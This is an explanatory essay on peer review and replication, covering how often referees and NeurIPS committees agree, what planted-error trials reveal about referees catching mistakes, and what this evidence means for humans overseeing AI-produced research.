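# Peer review, replication and the difficulty of judging research claims

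## What has to be judged, and who judges it

Peer review is the assessment of research by other specialists before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Replication is the repetition of a study with new data to see whether it gives the same result. Other checks take less work than replication, such as reading a paper for errors, running software over its numbers or reanalysing its data. All of these help a reader decide whether to believe a paper's claims, but they differ a good deal in how much work they take and what they miss. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* (Hamilton, Fraser and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that over 65,000 English-language journals use peer review and that researchers volunteer 68.5 million hours a year for it.

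This evidence also matters to people who want to oversee research done by AI systems. Many of their plans have humans check work they could not have produced themselves, which is feasible only if judging expert work is much easier than doing it. People disagree about whether it is, and peer review offers a long record of experts trying to judge such work.

### From submission to publication

The authors send a manuscript to a journal, and an editor reads it first. At *Nature*, as its editor-in-chief Skipper (2021) explains in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, staff editors with research experience ask how new the work is and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. If a manuscript falls short, they reject it without consulting anyone outside the journal, which is called desk rejection. The rest go to referees, outside experts who advise on the manuscript. *Nature* typically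 uses two or three, and its sister journal *Nature Cancer* uses two to four, mostly three, according to *From the editor's desk*. The editor picks them to cover different parts of the paper. The referees write reports, the authors revise and reply, and the referees read the new version. This can repeat several times before the editor accepts or rejects the paper.

The editor makes the decision, and outsiders see little of how. Hamilton and colleagues surveyed 322 editors in ecology, economics, medicine, physics and psychology, about a fifth of those they approached. Of the journals, 57% use single-blind review, in which the referees know who the authors are but the authors don't know who the referees are, and another 36% use double-blind review, in which neither side knows the other. Only four editors said their journal publishes the referees' reports. Fifty-five thought it acceptable to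 edit a report because the editor disagreed with its recommendation, and 22 of them would do so without the referee's permission.

In machine learning, the leading outlets include conferences, which follow the same steps on a fixed calendar. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and accepted about a quarter. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who ran the review process that year as its chairs, describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers took part, and nearly every paper received at least three reviews. Authors had one week to respond, and then an area chair, whose job is roughly that of a journal editor, made a recommendation.

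A rejected paper often appears somewhere else. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020), an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. He believed that 73 contained false data and later found 24 such trials in print, only three of them in *Anaesthesia*.

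After publication, any reader can write to the editor, post comments, re-analyse the data or repeat the study. The journal may respond with a correction, a statement of concern or a retraction, which is its formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. This can be slow. *Anaesthesia* published one trial in March 2019 after five revisions, and did not ask for the patient-level spreadsheet until that month. When Carlisle sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found blocks of copied values. The journal printed a statement of concern and asked the authors' institution to investigate, but was still waiting more than a year later.

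Routine outside refereeing is newer than many scientists suppose. Physics Today's *In referees we trust?* (2017) describes how Albert Einstein took offence in 1936 when *Physical Review* showed his paper to an anonymous specialist, and took the paper elsewhere. The journal began requiring refereeing for all papers only in the 1960s. *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research* dates the same change to 1973 at *Nature* and 1976 at *The Lancet*. In *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of "Peer Review"*, the historian Baldwin (2018) argues that the idea that science needs refereeing to be legitimate arose in the United States during the Cold War, where scientists faced political attacks on their funding in the 1970s.

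The origin of refereeing affects what one can expect of it. The Royal Society began commissioning written reports in the 1830s and soon used them mainly to avoid printing anything embarrassing. Refereeing was not originally designed to catch fraud or certify accuracy. According to Physics Today, Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the publisher PLOS, said in 2014 that peer review means that "a few (1–4) people read it over and didn't see any major problems."

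### What referees do not see

A referee normally works from the manuscript, which includes the text, tables, figures and perhaps a supplement. The data on individual patients, the analysis code, the laboratory notebooks and the original images usually stay with the authors. Of the journals in Hamilton and colleagues' survey, 57% encouraged authors to share data without requiring it and 12% required a deposit in a repository, but those rules concern what readers can get after publication. A referee can ask for raw data during review. Of 210 editors who took a clear position, 200 would pass on such a request, though few would make acceptance depend on the authors' response.

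Referees seldom ask for data and code, at least where the venue has no rule about them. Most of the reviewers interviewed for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, a small study, did not ask for that reason. Without the data and code, even a specialist in statistics can judge only whether the methods as described suit the question. *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* points out that such a referee cannot vouch that the authors programmed the methods correctly.

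Editors who did ask for data have had very different replies. *No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) describes requests for raw data for 41 of the 180 manuscripts Miyakawa had handled at *Molecular Brain*. Authors withdrew 21, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the material they sent was insufficient. He raises the possibility that some of the data never existed, though an author may also withdraw because another journal will ask for less. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports on 68 trials at *Anaesthesia*, where such requests were routine. Authors supplied patient-level data for 87% of the trials and code for 35%. The two rates are hard to compare because Miyakawa chose his 41 manuscripts and judged whether the material was adequate, while Bramley did not test whether the files yielded the published numbers. For six of the *Anaesthesia* trials, the request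 alone prompted authors to report errors they wanted to correct.

In his survey, Carlisle identified false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet (44%), and in 6 of the 373 for which he had only the manuscript (2%). Selection explains part of the gap, because he at first requested spreadsheets only for trials that looked suspicious, and later for all trials from the countries that submitted the most. But he also found that most of the trials with false data had unremarkable summary figures, so a referee with only the manuscript would have had little evidence of the problem.

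### Four ways for a claim to be wrong

Suppose a trial reports that a new drug halves pain after surgery, but the drug does nothing. The error could come from an honest mistake, chance, the choice of analysis or fabrication, and a check that exposes one of these may be useless against another.

An honest mistake might be a swapped label that makes the software treat the placebo group as the drug group. A careful referee can catch a mistake that shows in the text, such as an unsuitable statistical test or percentages that don't add up. A mistake in the code or spreadsheet shows up when somebody re-runs the analysis from the raw data. Re-running the analysis may not reveal a measurement fault, such as a badly calibrated instrument, because the raw data are themselves wrong.

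A false result can arise by chance even when the data are real and the analysis is correct. By convention, many fields call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. Twenty teams that each test a different useless drug can therefore expect about one significant result between them. The paper reporting it may look exactly like a paper about a drug that works, and only new data can show that the result was due to chance.

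Analysis choices sit between the two. If the researchers measured pain in six ways and reported the one that favoured the drug, the chance of a spurious success rises from 5% to about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶, if the six measures are independent of one another). This can happen without any intent to deceive. A reader can compare the paper with a plan registered before the researchers saw the data, where one exists, or other analysts can take the same data and make their own defensible choices. UOC's *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions* reports that 457 analysts did this for 100 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. It found that 74% of their re-analyses reached the original conclusion, but all five analysts agreed with that conclusion for only about a third of the studies.

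Fabrication means inventing data or results. Re-running the analysis is a poor way to detect it, since an invented spreadsheet can produce the same numbers as the paper. A pattern in the detailed records, or a conflict with other papers by the same people, usually reveals it. Carlisle describes a trial in which he noticed only at the fourth revision that a column repeated the same sequences of numbers. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up.

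These checks can show that something is wrong without showing which of the four it is. A statistical test of whether a trial's groups looked randomly allocated had exposed fabricators. It also led to the retraction of PREDIMED, a well-known trial of the Mediterranean diet, which Carlisle counts as the only one of his earlier detections that did not involve deceit. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* rightly says that an assessment of the publication can establish errors, impossible values or copied images, but only an investigation can establish whether the cause was an honest error or fraud. A failed replication is even less specific, because one would expect it after any of the four.

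### Terms for the checks and their accuracy

Researchers long used "reproducible" and "replicable" interchangeably. The definitions below follow SCORE, a project that assessed about 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit in Washington, ran it from 2019 to 2026. The center's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* adds "repeatability" as the umbrella term for the first three terms below. The examples again use the pain drug.

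| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | The same data and the same analysis give the reported result | A second analyst runs the authors' code on their spreadsheet and also finds that pain halved |
| Robustness | The same data and other reasonable analyses give a similar result | The benefit remains when the analyst treats patients who dropped out differently |
| Replicability | New data that test the same claim give a similar result | Another hospital recruits new patients and finds the benefit again |
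| Detection rate | The share of real flaws that a check finds | Referees spot 3 of the 10 errors in a manuscript: 30% |
| False-positive rate | The share of sound items that a check wrongly flags | Software flags 5 of 100 sound trials: 5% |
| Base rate | How common a flaw is among the papers before any check | 10 of every 100 submitted trials contain invented data: 10% |

"The same data" can mean either the authors' final, cleaned dataset or the raw data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles from the cleaned dataset and 28.4% from the raw data.

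The last three terms belong together, because how often a flag is right depends on all three. Suppose a check finds 80% of flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 250 of 1,000 papers are flawed, it flags 200 of them and 75 of the 750 sound papers, so 73% of the flags are right. If only 20 are flawed, it flags 16 of them and 98 sound papers, so only 14% of the flags are right. The share of flags that are right is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate.

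The value of *b* is usually a guess. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables* cites estimates that about 25% of randomised trials have serious flaws, from honest mistakes to fraud. One of the two sources for that figure is Carlisle's survey, which sampled suspect trials first and relied on a single judge.

### Judging without an answer key

A research claim can almost never be checked against a known answer, as an exam can. If there were an independent way to learn whether a drug works, nobody would have needed the trial. The flaw may also be in files that nobody has opened, and the institutions that could open them are often reluctant to do so. *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty getting universities to investigate suspicious trials. Carlisle acknowledges that his verdicts are his opinion, that he sometimes found false data only at a second or third look, and that he was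 more willing to distrust authors who had submitted a bad trial before. Nobody knows how many of those 153 trials really contained false data, so his 44% is neither a detection rate nor a base rate.

Researchers who study the checks have three ways around the problem. One is to plant known flaws in a manuscript, send it to referees and count how many of the flaws they report. This gives a real detection rate, but only for the kinds of flaw the researchers thought to plant. It measures false positives less well, because a referee who complains about something else may have found a genuine fault that the researchers overlooked.

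Another method is to give the same work to independent judges and compare their verdicts. In 2021, the NeurIPS chairs sent each of 882 papers to two committees that did not know of each other. The committees disagreed on 23% of them. If every paper had one correct verdict, one committee would be wrong in each disagreement, so the average committee would have erred on at least 11.5% of the papers. The true figure could be much higher, since both committees can be wrong when they agree. But a borderline paper may have no correct verdict, because a conference selects for interest as well as soundness.

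The remaining way to judge a claim is to repeat the study, which is the most direct test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that SCORE's teams did this for 274 claims and obtained a significant result in the original direction for 151. But chance and mistakes can affect the repeat too, and the two studies may disagree because the patients or the setting changed. SCORE used thirteen methods for deciding whether a replication had succeeded. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested such methods and found that they were not reliable at typical sample sizes, so one original study and one repeat often provide too little information to decide either way.

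## How often referees agree

An editor who sends a manuscript to a second referee often gets a different verdict. Since at least the 1960s, researchers have measured how often referees disagree. Frequent disagreement limits how accurate referees can be on average, although agreement does not show that they are right.

### Two measures of agreement

The obvious measure is the share of manuscripts on which two judges give the same verdict, but this makes them look better than they are. Two referees who each reject nine papers in ten at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

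κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge accepts. Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, for example, two committees accepted 206 and 195 of the 882 papers and disagreed on 203, so they agreed on 679, and *p*ₒ is 0.770. By chance, both would accept a paper with probability 0.234 × 0.221 = 0.052 and both would reject it with probability 0.766 × 0.779 = 0.597, so *p*ₑ is 0.649. Kappa is therefore 0.121 / 0.351, or about 0.35. The committees' agreement was roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect. This estimate is slightly high because it counts as agreement the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without them, kappa is 0.31.

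Kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the papers:

*r* = σ²(papers) / (σ²(papers) + σ²(referees))

The second variance covers everything that makes two referees score the same paper differently. In this simple model, *r* is also the expected correlation between two referees' scores. If *r* is 0.34, about a third of the variation in scores comes from differences between papers and two thirds from disagreement between referees. The value depends on the papers as well as the referees. Equally careful referees will have a lower intraclass correlation on a batch of similar papers than on a mixed batch, because less of the variation in their scores comes from the papers.

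### Agreement at journals

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17. For studies of scores, the mean was 0.34 on the intraclass correlation scale.

They tested seven possible reasons why some studies found more agreement than others. The academic field, the decade, blinding, the choice of statistic and whether referees read abstracts or full papers made no significant difference. Some of these comparisons were weak. For example, only three of the 44 coefficients came from journals known to use double-blind review. Larger studies found less agreement, and so did studies that described their rating scale. These two factors concern the quality of the studies more than the refereeing, and together they accounted for 87% of the variation between studies.

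Bornmann and colleagues infer that small studies tended to be published only when they found high agreement, and that reports of high agreement are therefore less credible. If that is right, 0.34 is probably too high. Their alternative calculation, which gives large studies more weight, yields 0.23.

### Two committees for the same paper

These figures are for single referees, but a journal or conference usually consults several and lets them respond to one another. The NeurIPS experiments are valuable because they repeated the whole review process.

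Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the experiment they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers randomly into two committees, but split the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each paper had at least three reviewers on each committee, and its authors replied to each committee separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Before seeing the results, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. They disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common, which gives a kappa of 0.33.

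The 2021 chairs used a similar design on more papers. They drew a separate random split of reviewers for each paper and put the two copies under different senior area chairs. Authors learned of the experiment just before the reviews came out. On average, the other committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that one committee had accepted. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, that figure would have been about 77%. The other committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that one committee had rejected.

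"Half the accepted papers would change" and "the committees agreed on 77% of papers" describe the same result, though the first sounds much worse. The committees agreed easily on many rejections, and most of the disagreement was among the much smaller group of papers that at least one of them accepted.

Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become more random as submissions to the conference increased more than fivefold, though many researchers believed it had. But the 2014 experiment was too small to rule out a moderate change. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted somewhere between 38% and a little over 60% of the papers accepted that year.

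One flaw in the 2021 experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement between the two committees. The chairs asked authors to respond to each committee independently, but for 50 papers the authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores.

### Why stricter selection made outcomes more arbitrary

The 2021 committees also recorded which papers they would move up or down if the conference had more or less room, and which deserved a talk ("oral" or "spotlight") instead of only a poster. From these records, the chairs could estimate the results of a stricter or more lenient conference.

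| What the conference accepts | Acceptance rate | Papers on which the committees disagree | Accepted papers the other committee rejects | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only papers chosen for talks | 3.1% | 5.8% | 88.8% | 8% |
| Actual choices, minus the weaker posters | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual choices | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual choices, plus the stronger rejections | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

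The disagreement rate falls as the conference becomes stricter, but only because both committees reject nearly everything. The last column, which is essentially kappa, shows their agreement getting closer to chance. One committee picked 29 papers for talks and the other picked 25, and three papers were on both lists. A likely reason is that the papers near a high threshold are all fairly good, so the differences between them are small compared with the noise in the scores. The choice of talks also depends on how many people would find the paper interesting, which is partly a matter of taste.

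François (2015), in *Arbitrariness of peer review*, proposes a simple model in which committees reliably reject papers that fail basic standards and accept the rest at random with a fixed probability. If a share *x* of papers meets the standards and the conference accepts a share π of all papers, a second committee would reject a share 1 − π/*x* of the papers the first accepted. From early figures for 2014, François estimated *x* at 56% and argued that conferences should accept about that share of papers, which would remove most of the arbitrariness.

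The later data do not support this. With the 2021 figures, *x* comes to about 46%, and the model predicts that at an acceptance rate of 34.4% the other committee would reject only 25% of accepted papers, whereas the chairs' estimate in the table is 42.7%. There doesn't seem to be a clear group of adequate papers that every committee would accept if it had the space. Accepting more papers would save some good ones from an unlucky rejection, but it would also let in papers on which the committees disagree.

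No conference appears to have repeated the two-committee experiment in 2025 or 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning conference review, still relies on the 2014 and 2021 experiments. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) tried to estimate disagreement without a new experiment. Huang used the public scores of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to separate differences between papers from noise between reviewers, and then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend.

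Those rates may be too low. Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS papers that reached a decision. The real committees disagreed on 26.6% of them, but the method gave a rate of 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, the usual number that year.

### Agreement on grant proposals

Funders have a harder task than journals because they judge work that nobody has done yet. In the classic experiment, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) sent new reviewers proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on. According to a critique by Harnad, they used 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals from each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The new reviews would have reversed enough decisions to persuade Cole that researchers lack a consensus about work at the frontier. Reviewers agreed no more in physics than in the social sciences. Harnad complains that the published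 report omitted crucial details, so he had to guess at parts of the method.

Pier and colleagues (2018) reported a more extreme result. They recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process with 25 real proposals and found an intraclass correlation of exactly zero. Other authors took this as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that the study does not show this, because the NIH had funded all 25 proposals. Studying only successful proposals makes σ²(papers) small, so the intraclass correlation falls towards zero even if the reviewers' scores are no noisier than usual. In 2,076 NIH applications covering the full range of quality, they found an intraclass correlation of 0.34 for a single reviewer. In a set of 72 applications to another programme, it was 0.37. When they kept only the top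 two thirds or so, the estimate dropped to zero in both sets. They add that with two or three reviewers per proposal, the standard estimation method can return exactly zero when the true value is higher.

Erosheva and colleagues raise a good objection to the claim that reviewers cannot judge proposals at all, but their demonstration probably overstates how much measured agreement falls when only the top applications are compared. They identified the top applications with the same scores whose agreement they then measured. This removes more of the variation than selection by a separate panel, which is how the 25 proposals that Pier and colleagues used were chosen.

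The objection also does little to reassure applicants, because funders mostly have to choose among good proposals, where reviewers agree least. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* examined whether pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

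### Resubmitting published papers

The psychologists Peters and Ceci (1982) tested whether journals would agree with their own earlier decisions. They resubmitted published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' names and institutions with invented ones. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) reports that only three of the 38 editors and reviewers involved noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went on to review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

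Nine papers is a small sample, and noise is not the only explanation for this result, which is often cited as proof that refereeing is random. If journals rejected published papers half the time on a second review, as at NeurIPS, the chance of eight or more rejections out of nine would be only about 2%. The journals may have been more selective than NeurIPS, which would raise the expected number of reversals. The papers may also have seemed less original a few years later.

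The authors' reputations may also have helped the first time. At the WSDM conference in 2017, reviewers who could see the authors' identities favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than did reviewers of the same papers who could not. If so, the experiment shows bias as well as noise, and hiding names may reduce the bias but won't reduce the noise.

### What more referees would achieve

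The usual remedy for noise is to average more judgements. If the referees' errors are independent, averaging *n* scores divides the error variance by *n*. The reliability of the average then follows from the Spearman-Brown formula, where *r* is the reliability of a single referee:

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.34 for a single referee, the average rating from two referees has a reliability of 0.51, from three 0.61 and from five 0.72. Reaching 0.80 takes eight referees, or fourteen if the true value of *r* for journals is closer to Bornmann and colleagues' lower estimate of 0.23. The first few extra referees help a good deal, but each adds less than the one before and takes about as much work. A venue that went from three referees to eight would need nearly three times as many reviews from the same pool of volunteers.

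The formula also overestimates how well committees agree, because their members influence one another. Cortes and Lawrence estimated from the 2014 scores that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation came from the paper and half from the individual reviewer's opinion. They regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But averages should agree better than single scores, and with *r* = 0.50 and three reviewers, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.75.

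Some of the agreement within a committee may have come from the discussion and not the paper, as reviewers read each other's reviews and moved closer together. Discussion may settle disputes within a committee, but it did little to increase agreement between committees. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the discussion and 0.586 after it.

### Is disagreement a good thing?

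Some people defend low agreement. An editor may choose a statistician and a clinician because they will notice different things, and if they always agreed, one of them would be redundant. On this view, a low intraclass correlation shows that the editor chose well.

Disagreement between referees can be useful, particularly when the aim is to find flaws. An editor learns more from two referees who each find a different real error than from two who find the same one. To study the separate question of how many errors referees find, researchers have planted errors in manuscripts.

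But the NeurIPS results weaken this defence. If specialists on a committee complement each other, their combined views should produce a balanced verdict, and another committee with a similar mix should reach much the same one. Yet the two committees disagreed about as often as the tables above show. The 2021 chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews for the disputed papers. In 48% of responses they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in just 7% they said the other committee had been right. In some cases, though, one committee had missed an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had found, which is not a legitimate difference of perspective.

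A related defence is that referees see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently, one rewarding originality and another rigour. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring these qualities separately for that reason. If different weights were the main problem, referees should agree more on each quality than on the overall score. Erosheva and colleagues cite research on grant proposals that found similar or lower agreement on criteria such as originality and methodology.

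In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed the largest recent dataset, 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Stable differences between reviewers, such as a habit of scoring unusually far from colleagues, accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Another 24% came from the applications, some of which divided reviewers more than others, and 55% remained unexplained. Reviewers chosen for subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to disagree less. Specialists may contribute distinct knowledge, or they may just have stronger opinions. The unexplained variation could include both valuable differences of view and differences that would appear if the same person were asked on another day.

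Pursuing agreement for its own sake would be a mistake. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models agree with each other more often than human committees do, but this does not by itself show that they choose better papers.

### Scores, citations and co-authors

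To test whether reviewers' quality scores predicted a paper's influence, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

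That may be too strong, since Erosheva and colleagues' objection about grants applies here too. Accepted papers all had high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation, even if reviewers judge good papers as accurately as bad ones. Citations are also an imperfect test because they measure attention, which a sound but unfashionable paper may never get. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

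Grant scores show a similar pattern. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. A reanalysis found that this association came almost entirely from the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, where the funding cutoff usually falls, scores barely predicted citations.

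Authors often disagree with referees and with each other about how good their papers are, even though they have the data and have spent months on the work. The 2021 NeurIPS chairs surveyed authors, who typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, though only about a quarter got in. When an author had one paper accepted and another rejected, the author ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Co-authors who had written several papers together also disagreed about a third of the time on which was better, compared with half the time if they had guessed. If one paper really was better and each co-author independently had the same chance of picking it, that chance would be only about four in five.

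Authors' rankings do contain some information. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* cites a study of ICML 2023, another machine-learning conference, which found that adjusting review scores to fit authors' rankings of their own papers gave better estimates of the scores reviewers in general would give. But the disagreement between co-authors suggests that referees' limited time and access to data are only part of the problem. The chairs had asked for rankings by scientific contribution, and people who know the papers equally well can disagree about that even if none of them has missed an error.

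## Whether referees find errors

The main trials that test whether referees notice planted errors come from medical journals. Referees in these trials found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

### How a planted-error trial works

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) describe the largest of these trials in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work, a subject that referees from any medical specialty could follow. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and locations, and inserted 14 errors into each paper, nine of which they classed as major and five as minor.

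About 600 referees for the medical journal *BMJ* agreed to take part. They received the papers much as they would ordinary submissions, with the journal's standard guidance and a three-week deadline, but they knew that the papers were part of a study.

Two researchers then read each report and separately counted the major errors it mentioned, without knowing who had written it or whether that person had been trained. Their counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91. Two editors who rated the general quality of the same reports agreed less well, at 0.65. Counting errors is therefore a more reliable way to score a referee than asking an editor to rate the report's quality.

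Most of a planted-error paper is sound, whereas a hoax paper may be nonsense throughout. Researchers have since used planted-error papers to test language models.

### How many errors referees found

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted. They sent it to 420 referees, and 221 replied. On average, those who replied commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring referees to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number.

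Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. Their referees missed two thirds of the major ones.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues report that referees in the *BMJ* trial found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). The figures for the second and third papers may be slightly high, because referees who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

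Referees noticed some errors much more often than others. In all three papers, they were most likely to spot biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to groups that can make the groups differ from the start. They were especially poor at noticing errors about the study's context.

Some referees must also have been considerably more thorough than others. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers, gives the standard deviation of the number of errors found in the first paper as 1.9. If all the referees had been equally good and had found each error independently, it would have been at most 1.4.

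### What three referees find together

An editor with three reports can combine them, so an error gets through only if all three referees miss it. If each referee finds 29% of the errors, and every error is equally easy to find, the chance that three independent referees all miss a given error is 0.71³, or 36%, so together they find 64% of the errors.

But errors are not equally easy to find. If *pᵢ* is the chance that a randomly chosen referee finds error *i*, the share that *n* referees find together is

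*Dₙ* = 1 − the average of (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all the errors

Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 50% chance of detection by each referee, and half are hard, with a 7% chance. A single referee still finds about 29% of the errors on average, but three referees together now find only 54%.

| Referees | All errors equally easy (29%) | Easy errors (50%) | Hard errors (7%) | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
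| 1 | 29% | 50% | 7% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 14% | 44% |
| 3 | 64% | 88% | 20% | 54% |
| 5 | 82% | 97% | 30% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 99.9% | 52% | 76% |

The split into 50% and 7% is only an illustration, but whenever errors vary in difficulty, extra referees mostly find the easy ones again. In this example, it would take 23 referees to find 80% of the hard errors.

Differences between referees do not change these averages if the editor picks referees at random, but an editor who chooses well can do better. Suppose one of the three is a statistician who finds half of the errors that are hard for everyone else. The three together then find 57% of the hard errors instead of 20%, more than ten ordinary referees would find. There is some evidence that this works in practice. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) cites two randomised trials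 in which adding a statistical referee improved the final manuscript.

### Are the trials fair to referees?

One objection is that the trials are artificial. Referees may make less effort on a paper they know is a test, or more effort because their work will be marked. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Some of their referees searched the literature and found the original paper. Some of these assumed that the test version must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder.

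Godlee and colleagues partly tested this objection by including a group of referees who did not know they were in a study. Together, these referees and an otherwise identical group who did know found an average of 1.9 weaknesses, and performance did not differ significantly between any of the study's groups. Knowing about the study therefore probably made little difference. However, nearly half the referees never sent a report, and those who did may have been more conscientious than usual.

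A referee might also stop after finding one fatal flaw, which would make the error counts too low for referees who recommended rejection. But referees who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and Schroter and colleagues found that they reported fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation in each paper, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection. Stopping early may have lowered the overall average, but it cannot explain why so many referees found nothing bad enough to reject the paper.

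The most serious objection is that an editor doesn't need a complete list of errors, because one good reason is enough to reject a paper. Referees look much better when judged by whether they recommended rejection. Of those given no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper and 74% the third. By comparison, 28% of ordinary reviews at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* between 2004 and 2008 recommended rejection. Most of the *BMJ* referees seem to have recognized that something was badly wrong, even though they missed most of the errors.

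This is a point in favour of refereeing, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not send anyone a version without the planted errors, so nobody knows how many referees would have rejected that too. The papers were also much worse than those the *BMJ* usually sends out. Each referee had nine major errors to find, any of which could be a reason for rejection, while many real papers may have only one. On the figures above, three referees would all miss a single error of average difficulty 36% of the time and a single hard one 80% of the time.

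An incomplete list of errors matters even when the editor rejects the paper, because the authors can correct the errors the referees mentioned and send the paper to another journal with the rest still in it.

### The effect of a positive result

How closely referees look for errors also depends on what the paper found. Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a report on a well-designed but invented trial. One reported a benefit and the other reported no difference between the groups, but they were otherwise identical and contained the same planted errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reports that 210 referees for two orthopaedic journals each reviewed one version, and that those given the positive version were significantly more likely to recommend it.

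Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that referees found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference and 0.41 in the positive version. They also scored the positive version's methods higher, at 8.24 against 7.53, although the methods sections were identical.

Referees have some reason to look harder at the methods when a trial finds no difference, because the trial may have been too small or too crude to detect one. But a flaw in a trial that reports a benefit is at least as dangerous, since doctors may start using the treatment. If referees find half as many errors in positive papers, they are missing more of the errors that could do the most harm.

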